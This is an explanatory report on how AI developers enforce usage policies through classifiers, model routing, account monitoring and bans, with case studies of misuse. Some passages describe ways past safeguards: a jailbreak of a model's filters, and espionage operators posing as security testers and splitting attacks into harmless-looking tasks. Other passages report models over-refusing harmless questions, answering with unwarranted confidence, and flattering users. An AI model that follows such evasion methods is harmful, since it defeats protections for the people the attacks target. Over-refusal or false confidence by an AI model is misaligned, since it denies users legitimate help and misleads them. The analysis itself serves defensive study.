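Anthropic could ask the company how it handles such questions, but it would first need a reason to. If the company and the clinic both ignored the rule to save money, Anthropic might learn of the breach only after a patient complained. A ban on writing malware is easier for a developer to enforce, because the malware appears in the model's answer. When a rule requires someone to act outside the conversation, the developer depends largely on the honesty of the company building on its model.

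### Cloud sales, fine-tuning and deleted records

A developer may not see the conversations if the builder buys the model through a cloud company, as with Amazon's Bedrock. Under Anthropic's terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, the company received data such as each customer's volume of use, but not the content (Anthropic, 2024). A sudden rise in volume might have come from spam or from a product becoming popular, and Anthropic would have had to ask the customer which it was.

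Google both develops models and runs a cloud, but it did not log every customer's requests for abuse monitoring. According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, it kept such logs only for customers on its standard cloud terms who did not pay by invoice, and those customers could apply to opt out. Authorised employees could read prompts that the system had flagged and ask the customer to explain them. Google probably knows its invoiced customers better than it knows those who sign up with a credit card, but it does not have the same knowledge of the people who use the invoiced customers' apps.

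A builder that fine-tunes a hosted model changes it after the developer has tested it for safety. For example, a company might train the model further on thousands of its own customer-service emails so that the answers match the company's tone. The developer still runs the resulting model and can withdraw it, but further training can weaken a model's refusals whether or not the builder intends this. The developer can inspect the training examples, but a model trained on harmless-looking examples may still be harmful. The developer would have to test each new version to know how it behaves, and it may have thousands of builders. In the EU, a builder that modifies a model extensively enough can become its legal provider.

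Builders can also customise a model by changing the filters around it. In an early version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, from February 2024, Google told builders to lower the safety settings only if their product required it. Google reserved the right to review applications with lowered settings, which would let it look more closely at the products with the weakest protection.

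A host that agrees to keep no data can't review past conversations for misuse. If a customer of SpaceXSI chooses zero data retention, SpaceXSI deletes the content after delivering the answer or an hour after processing, whichever comes first. It keeps no logs for any purpose, including safety, and warns customers that it could not produce a deleted conversation even under a subpoena. SpaceXSI can still block requests as they arrive.

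SpaceXSI's terms forbid builders to intentionally send it personal data except under this setting, in which SpaceXSI keeps nothing. Builders must also make reasonable efforts to stop their users from doing so. An app whose users routinely type in names and addresses therefore has to use the setting. This protects those users if anyone breaks into SpaceXSI's systems, but any later investigation of misuse then depends on the builder's own records. SpaceXSI lets the builder decide which records to keep, subject to the law.

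### What companies disclose about enforcement

Developers publish their usage policies far more readily than they explain how they enforce them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws on the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published what they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Several companies explained their enforcement more fully for the index's 2024 edition.

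The overall trend then reversed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to effects on the economy. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Part of the drop may have come from the researchers revising the indicators and adding companies, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

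Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects that use has. US companies scored slightly better than others, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Outsiders can therefore read a developer's rules but usually cannot find out how often users break them. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, and more, with two exceptions. One was its policy on retaining and deleting data, which affects how far back it can investigate misuse.

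A transparency score measures how much a company discloses about enforcing its rules, not how well it enforces them. A company that describes a poor system in detail could outscore one that catches a great deal of misuse but doesn't report it. But without such disclosures, outsiders have to take a developer's word that its policy has any effect.

### Vague rules and lawful speech

Developers choose many of these rules themselves, and some are hard to interpret. OpenAI's policy does not define "appropriate" involvement by a licensed professional. SpaceXSI forbids users to "provide or receive advice about securities" as an example of breaking the rules of a regulated industry. This is probably aimed at unlicensed advisers, but read literally, it also forbids asking Grok whether to buy a particular share. Vague rules give users little warning and leave the developer a great deal of discretion,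 which matters most to a builder whose whole business depends on one account.

Developers have some good reasons to write usage policies in broad terms. A precise list can miss misuse that the developer did not foresee, such as the spam for dubious medical products that OpenAI found among GPT-3's early users, and people can work around it. Detail also makes a policy longer and harder to read. Anthropic's policy defines its terms much more carefully than SpaceXSI's, but few people will read thousands of words before asking for help with a letter. A fair process can make up for some of the vagueness. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and Anthropic states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

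A clear rule can still forbid lawful speech. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning has no exception for honest campaigns, so it appears to cover a council candidate who wants help with a truthful leaflet. In 2025 Anthropic replaced its own blanket prohibitions on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Its ban on impersonation now exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. But Anthropic still forbids "conspiratorial narratives" that target a person or group, wording that might worry a reporter with early evidence of a real cover-up.

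The usual reply is that a private company may turn down lawful work, and that the candidate can write the leaflet without AI or use another model. This is convincing as long as developers' rules differ, as they do on campaigning, but it would be less convincing if a few companies supplied most of the tools people write with and all banned the same things.

Anthropic's change also shows that a developer can prohibit deception without restricting ordinary politics. This narrower rule is harder to enforce because a developer can easily recognise a campaign leaflet but may not be able to tell from the text alone who paid for it or whether its claims are true.

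### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that rejects a developer's rules can buy a different model. A government can also use its legal powers against the developer, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

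These two limits were much narrower than Anthropic's general policy, which now bans weapons development, battlefield management and most tracking of people without their consent. Anthropic can relax such rules for government customers, but it would not give up these two. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February. ConductAtlas lists federal and defence contractors among those affected, so the consequences could extend beyond the government's own use of Claude.

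Anthropic challenged the government in court, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

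Because the designations rested on different laws, Anthropic could win one case and lose the other. But the appeals ruling is a problem for any developer that wants to enforce its rules against a government. A developer can enforce its rules because it can change the model or stop supplying it, and the court treated that kind of influence as a danger.

The government's concern has some basis, since an army that relies on a model could be in serious trouble if its supplier changed or withdrew it during an operation. The government can also argue that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. However, it could have met both concerns by buying from another supplier. The designation went further and put pressure on a supplier that had refused to drop its conditions.

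On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. So far, Anthropic has kept its two limits, but only by accepting a designation it has not managed to overturn. OpenAI now publishes somewhat similar conditions for national security customers, including prohibitions concerning mass domestic surveillance and a requirement to preserve human judgment over the use of force.

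## Safeguards that act on each request

Developers enforce most of their usage policies automatically, while a model is answering. Employees could not read every request first, so developers train their models to refuse some requests and add software that can stop or redirect others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination "defense in depth", because no layer is reliable alone. The layers work best on requests that look dangerous and are much less effective when an innocent question gets a harmful answer.

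### One request through the layers

Suppose a programmer pastes the code of an online shop, perhaps someone else's, into a chatbot and asks where an attacker could break in.

The first limit is a cap on how much an account can use a model in a given period, regardless of what the programmer wrote. Developers often set such caps because computing capacity is scarce. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, for example, most subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. A cap also slows down anyone who wants to scan ten thousand shops, but it does not affect a single question about one shop.

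Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which it released in September, describes classifiers that check traffic in two stages. First, a simple detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it processes text. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model trained to judge such exchanges reviews it, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

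This arrangement saves money because the expensive check runs on only a fraction of the traffic. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first classifiers of this general type added about 24% to computing costs. A year later, it reported an increase of about 1% for a redesigned version that starts with a probe.

The checks on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, cover memory, files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's own words, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A web page that the model looks up could therefore trigger a block that the programmer could not have foreseen.

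If the classifiers let the request through, the model may still refuse it because of its training, but that training does not always carry over to new settings. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, gave one model six versions of a hazardous task that involved lighting a candle. The model refused every time in a chat and lit the candle every time in the robot simulator.

A model can also give a partial answer, like the scanner that GPT-5.5 offered in place of an attack. The programmer might get general advice on securing a login page but not a list of this shop's weak points. This helps an honest person more than a flat refusal, but the developer has to decide how much of an answer is safe.

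The response also depends on when the programmer asks. In June, Fable 5's classifiers blocked requests to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search for them in source code, which defenders usually have and outside attackers often lack. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled software, and would block the programmer if they next asked for a working exploit.

### Routing to a weaker model

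When one of Fable's classifiers blocks a request, the user often gets an answer from a different model. Anthropic introduced this system in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. If a request to Fable 5 concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user.

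Honest users whose requests were routed to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, got a somewhat worse answer instead of none. An attacker gained little, because on cybersecurity tasks Fable 5 with its safeguards performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Routing makes false alarms less harmful to users, so a developer can set its classifiers more strictly.

Application builders get less help by default. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and the builder must either write code that tries another model or turn on automatic fallback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells builders to plan for refusals, fallback and new billing rules. If a builder doesn't do this, its app may fail on a flagged request, and users may never learn why.

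Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is not an error rate. The rate also varied widely between users. Most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus, so a biologist would have noticed the safeguards far more often than a novelist.

Many of those blocks were deliberate. Anthropic blocks some requests it believes are harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, a practice it calls a safety margin. In August it rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help more people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, although questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design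 still went to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change let more dangerous requests through.

One of Fable 5's safeguards, which applied to requests for help with developing frontier AI models, at first took effect without any notice to users. After complaints, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it needs time to make one robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That is an advantage, but users who don't know a safeguard has affected their work can't correct for it or complain.

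People can sometimes circumvent any of these layers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

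Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company expects people to find other techniques and thinks full robustness is probably impossible.

### How often the checks are wrong

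A filter can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one. Several tests from 2026 measured both kinds of error, with very different results.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) trained a small classifier only to recognise requests to design toxins, using 300 such requests and 300 harmless ones about proteins, then tested it on new examples. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 general filters, and the table shows one that balances the two errors fairly evenly. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) used two ordinary language models to classify medical requests and tested them on 464 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. *SciHazard* (2026) instead put science questions to AI models and counted their refusals.

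| Test | System | Harmful requests missed or not refused | Harmless requests flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Toxin-design classifier | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| *TRACE* | PolyGuard-8B, checking prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| *MultiTurnPSB* | Claude Sonnet as classifier | 0.86% | 16% |
| *MultiTurnPSB* | GPT-4.1-mini as classifier | 5.4% | 45% |
| *SciHazard* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5% | 74.8% |

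The toxin classifier probably did so well because its task was narrow. The two medical classifiers may raise fewer false alarms in real use than they did in testing, because the harmless test prompts came from XSTest, which includes many questions written to sound dangerous. Real patients' questions would usually be easier to recognise as harmless.

*SciHazard* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless science questions more often than harmful ones. GPT-5.4 refused far fewer of the harmless questions (26.0%) and had the best harm score of the models tested, so frequent refusals evidently don't guarantee safety. Anthropic's tests found very low rates of unnecessary refusal for its later model Mythos 5. These results don't necessarily conflict with *SciHazard*'s, because the models differ and Anthropic's tests covered its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias rather than science.

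A filter's error rate can also change with the model it protects. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested one filter on six small open-weight models, using the same 1,000 harmless health questions for each. The filter wrongly flagged 3.1% of the questions with one model and 13.7% with another. A company that changes its model would have to retest its filter.

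Even low error rates produce many false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a developer uses the filter from *TRACE*. Out of a million requests, the filter would catch about 904 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 91,000 others, so fewer than one flagged request in a hundred would be harmful. With the toxin classifier's error rates, about one flagged request in eleven would be harmful. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a developer needs more evidence before closing an account.

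Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers on harmful examples, where they scored at the top of the scale, and on real requests to earlier Claude models. A language model identified the sessions that involved only defensive work. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Because the language model applied Anthropic's own policy, the test measured how well the classifiers follow that policy, but not whether the policy blocks the right requests.

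### Refusals that contain help

Counts of refusals are misleading if a model refuses in words and helps anyway. To study this, Hussain (2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*) sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance and read every response. The requests covered seven areas, from camera networks to inferring people's health or political views. Half were plain, and half used known methods of manipulating a model. Hussain sent them through the public website in spring 2026 without logging in, as a first-time user might.

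ChatGPT gave usable guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 manipulative ones. It complied least often with requests about disinformation and censorship (8 of 18), but it complied with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain concludes that the model did not detect that individually harmless capabilities can become dangerous together.

Some responses combined a refusal with the content it was supposed to withhold. In one, ChatGPT declined to help suppress political dissidents and then described how a government could use surveillance to find protest organisers. Hussain also found four refusals that came with working code or similar material. The code did less than the request asked for, but Hussain judged that it could still do harm. Two automated graders that researchers use in safety tests gave all four responses low harm scores. A developer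 that relies on such graders could count these responses as successful refusals.

Four cases are too few to show how common this is, and only one person coded the responses. Hussain chose the requests to explore what ChatGPT could produce, so the overall rate does not apply to ordinary users. Some requests also had legitimate uses, such as a facial-recognition system for hundreds of cameras, which could serve an airport or a secret police force. Much of the information is available elsewhere. But many of the plain requests specified covert monitoring or political targets, and ChatGPT often treated them as routine engineering.

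Hussain sent each request in a new conversation, but a real user could ask follow-up questions. Anthropic tests its models on longer conversations about tracking and surveillance, and it updated those tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new threats. A developer may discover other projects only by reviewing the whole account.

### Harm that nobody intends

A classifier trained to find malware or weapons won't catch a wrong answer to a permitted question, such as whether a patient should stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. A wrong dose looks much like a right one, so a filter would have to be better at medicine than the model to catch the mistake.

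Even chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic had to recalculate its figures to tell whether it had found, estimated or invented them, because it presented them all with the same confidence. Most patients could not do this. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. That trade-off may be acceptable in a quiz but could harm a patient who acts on a wrong answer.

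A filter against malicious use can worsen the answers to harmless questions. Fable 5's biology safeguards reduced the risk of a biological weapon, but before the August update they also sent some patients' everyday health questions to a less capable model.

Such filters sometimes prevent accidents. In *SayDo*, Anthropic's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 episodes. In 27 of them, the robot's plan would have mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. This accident happened to involve the kind of chemistry that a weapons filter might cover. Such a filter would not detect a badly placed candle, which can also kill someone.

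Delusions are harder to catch because they can grow over many messages. Someone who believes a television presenter is sending them secret signals might ask the model to help keep a diary of the signals, then to look for a pattern, and finally to write to the presenter. Each request, read on its own, could come from a novelist. The danger comes from the model agreeing with the user, which a check on the user's words would miss. Excessive flattery like GPT-4o's affects everyone who uses the model, so the developer has to correct it in training and test long conversations before release.

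A filter can often recognise talk of suicide or self-harm, but blocking the conversation may be the wrong response, because a person who is refused may stop asking for help. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to a more capable reasoning model. Fable's safeguards do the reverse and send suspect requests to a weaker model. A developer therefore needs to distinguish users who may harm others from those who may harm themselves, even when both ask about the same poison.

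### Distress detection, crisis referral and parental controls

A distress detector is a classifier that checks for signs that a user is at risk. Anthropic added one for suicide and self-harm to its Claude app in 2025. When it finds such signs, the app shows a banner that directs the user to helplines and other human support, and the user can continue the conversation.

Few conversations need this kind of safeguard, but they involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

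Developers' tests show that models are improving but do worse in longer conversations. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to nearly 99% of single messages that posed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The companies set these standards themselves, and the tests score only the model's answers, not whether anyone called a helpline or was safer afterwards.

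A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that they had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with these problems by changing its own app's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Other companies' apps don't receive those instructions automatically. A homework app built on one of these models could therefore still have these problems unless its builder wrote suitable instructions, and the builder might not know to do so.

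OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. A parent who links their account to the teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as memory and image generation. The teenager's account also gets stricter limits on content. If the system detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and may notify the parent.

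These controls work only if the family sets them up, and a teenager can unlink the account, although the parent is then notified. They don't protect someone who uses ChatGPT without an account, which was possible when Hussain tested it. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details, to protect teenagers whose parents had not set up the controls. If the estimate is wrong, a fifteen-year-old may get the adult version or an adult may have to prove their age.

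The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. An unnecessary helpline banner irritates the user only briefly, so a developer can show it often. A message to a teenager's parent may reveal something the teenager had good reason to keep private, and it could be dangerous if the parent is the cause of the distress. Human review can prevent some of these mistakes, but it delays the warning when the danger is real.

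## Monitoring accounts for misuse

Checks on single requests can miss misuse that is spread across several, so developers also monitor whole accounts, and their employees read some of the conversations that software flags. This monitoring catches people the filters missed. It also shows innocent users' conversations to strangers, and in the best-documented cases it detected the misuse only after the harm had begun.

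### From flag to appeal

Software first flags most cases. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Developers also accept reports from the public, but few people can make one because usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot. On a social network, by contrast, anyone who sees a threatening post can report it. People can still report a chatbot conversation that somebody has shared with them, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

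Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about a councillor who rejected his planning application, then about the councillor's public appearances, and a week later about bag searches at the town hall. Together these questions might be alarming, even though none is alarming alone. If software flags the account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. The man could be planning an attack or writing a thriller. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case to colleagues, who investigate it further and decide, among other things, whether to tell the police.

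Most violations are less serious. Depending on the severity of the violation, any legal requirements and the user's record, OpenAI may warn the user, block the sharing of a chat, or limit or end access, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A warning leaves the account open, but OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* says that further violations may lead to permanent deactivation. OpenAI emails temporarily suspended users a link to appeal. It aims to immediately ban users who plan or assist violence, and may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

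Banned users can appeal and supply more information. Anthropic explains in *Safeguards warnings and appeals* that they must log in with the banned account to reach its form. An appeal helps only if the developer reviews it properly. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter described losing an account after pasting in candidates' CVs for jobs that involve simulated attacks. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter and refused to consider another. The recruiter's explanation is plausible, since a professional tester's CV names many of the techniques a criminal would ask about, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

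### What stays on file

Conversations in an app generally stay in the user's history until the user deletes them, while OpenAI normally keeps API logs for no more than 30 days. Developers can keep flagged conversations much longer. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer privacy terms let it keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so it could still hold the scores from a mistaken flag after deleting the conversation.

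Warnings and bans require further records. A developer that treats repeat offenders more severely has to keep a record of its earlier warnings. After a ban, it needs some identifying detail, such as an email address or a payment card, to recognise the same person on a new account. OpenAI's description of its process gives no time limit for keeping either kind of record. Consumers whom Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete their account.

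### One account in a million

Like filters on requests, a system that looks for dangerous people would mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose a developer has a billion accounts, and one in a million belongs to someone planning serious violence. Its classifier catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 95% of correct flags and 1% of wrong ones.

| | People planning violence | Everyone else |
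|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept after human review | about 940 | about 10,000 |

About one in a thousand accounts the classifier flags belongs to someone planning violence. Human review narrows these to about 10,900 accounts and raises that share almost ninetyfold, but more than nine in ten of the remaining accounts still belong to people who are not planning violence. The classifier also misses about 10 people who are, and human reviewers wrongly clear about 50 more.

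The share of remaining cases that are real depends most on how rare planners are. If only one account in ten million belonged to a planner, that share would be below 1%. Because planners are so rare, wrong flags matter more than missed planners. A classifier that caught every planner would add about ten real cases to the final list, whereas one that wrongly flagged 0.01% of accounts instead of 0.1% would make nearly half of the listed cases real.

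Reviewing a million accounts once, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for fifty people. If the software rechecked every account each week and made mistakes at random, it would flag about 50 million innocent people at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same innocent people repeatedly, such as crime novelists, so its mistakes would affect fewer people but affect each of them more.

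These assumed error rates are optimistic. In the tests of request filters described earlier, the lowest false alarm rate was about 1%, though such tests often use harder examples than everyday conversation. A developer could reasonably look more closely at accounts with about a 9% chance of belonging to someone dangerous, but permanently banning them on that evidence alone would punish about ten innocent people for every dangerous person it stopped.

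### What developers report

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table adds figures from the January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 editions, and the appeals for late 2025 as quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
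| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic gives no reason for the nearly eightfold rise in bans. It also bans accounts for breaches of its other terms, including sign-ups from countries it does not serve, so the total is not a count of dangerous users. Anthropic based a separate analysis of cyber misuse on just 832 accounts it had banned under its cybersecurity rules in the year to March 2026.

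The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to almost 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or received appeals from different kinds of users. The 42,000 reversals are the closest thing to a public count of wrongful bans, but the true number is probably higher, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Some innocent users presumably switched to another company instead of appealing.

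Developers count reports of child sexual abuse more precisely. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material, and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The difference doesn't show that abuse is more common among OpenAI's users, since the companies differ in size and in their products. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known images. This method works well because investigators have already identified the images, but no comparable list exists for violent plans, such as a plan to attack a town hall.

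OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

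The operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as what to steal. The sustained activity eventually led to their detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second.

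By then, the group had used Claude at one technology company to search internal databases, extract data and sort the results by their value to spies. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams lasting access to some networks. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the victims also needed to know about the intrusion. Claude's mistakes limited the damage somewhat. It sometimes invented stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

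Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Closing the first account immediately may alert the group before investigators find the others, but leaving it open lets the attack continue. Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts it banned or when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked unnoticed.

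### Russian and Iranian influence operations

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns, a Russian one it named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

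Some of their fabrications had spread widely before OpenAI announced the bans. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a fake recording from May in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it amid protests. In Peru, the operators posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish outlet covered one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

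Much of the evidence came from the operators themselves. They mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". But OpenAI could not rely on the reports alone, because the operators exaggerated some successes and took credit for events they had not caused, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI therefore looked for confirmation outside its logs. For the Peruvian story, a local outlet had reported one of the school events.

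The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, the first from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The operation kept reaching readers for about fifteen months, until about the time OpenAI exposed it. News reports do not mention when OpenAI first noticed either group. The bans did not remove the published articles, and posts by one of the fake journalists were still on the US site Daily Kos when NPR asked about them.

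OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings measure a campaign's reach, but not how much ChatGPT contributed to it. The Russian operators used AI for only a minority of their material, and they could have impersonated a school authority without it. Linvill thinks the Iranian operators gained more, because ChatGPT helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

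### Why these reports contain no detection rate

A developer can't calculate its detection rate, the share of misuse cases it catches, because it doesn't know how many cases occurred. If it caught ten espionage campaigns in a year, its rate would be 100% if there were only ten and 10% if there were a hundred. For the same reason, a rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

The published cases are not a representative sample. For *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic selected the most notable and novel operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Detected operations may also differ from undetected ones. The spies made thousands of rapid requests, and the Russian propagandists wrote up their work in ChatGPT. A group that made requests more slowly and wrote its reports without AI would have left much less evidence.

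Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by having testers imitate it on accounts the monitoring team does not know about, then counting how many of those accounts the team finds. The estimate would cover only the kinds of misuse the testers had thought of.

Developers can also estimate the total number of accounts involved in misuse by comparing two independent searches, a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a developer's classifiers find 100 accounts involved in fraud, and tips from banks identify 50, of which the classifiers had already found 25. The classifiers found half of the accounts the banks identified, so they may have found half of all the accounts involved in fraud, which would suggest a total of 200. But a careful fraudster is likely to escape both searches, so the real total would probably be higher.

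### Work spread over accounts and companies

If a user divides a project among several accounts, each account shows only part of it. The developer can try to link the accounts through shared payment details, similar prompts or activity at the same times. Misuse is harder to detect when the account belongs to someone else, because the requests initially appear to come from an existing customer. Anthropic's September report describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group of data thieves and extortionists, used a stolen AI API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

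Human review can also be too slow to stop misuse. Another suspected affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. If a flag raised in the first hour had waited two days for a reviewer, the theft would already have been over.

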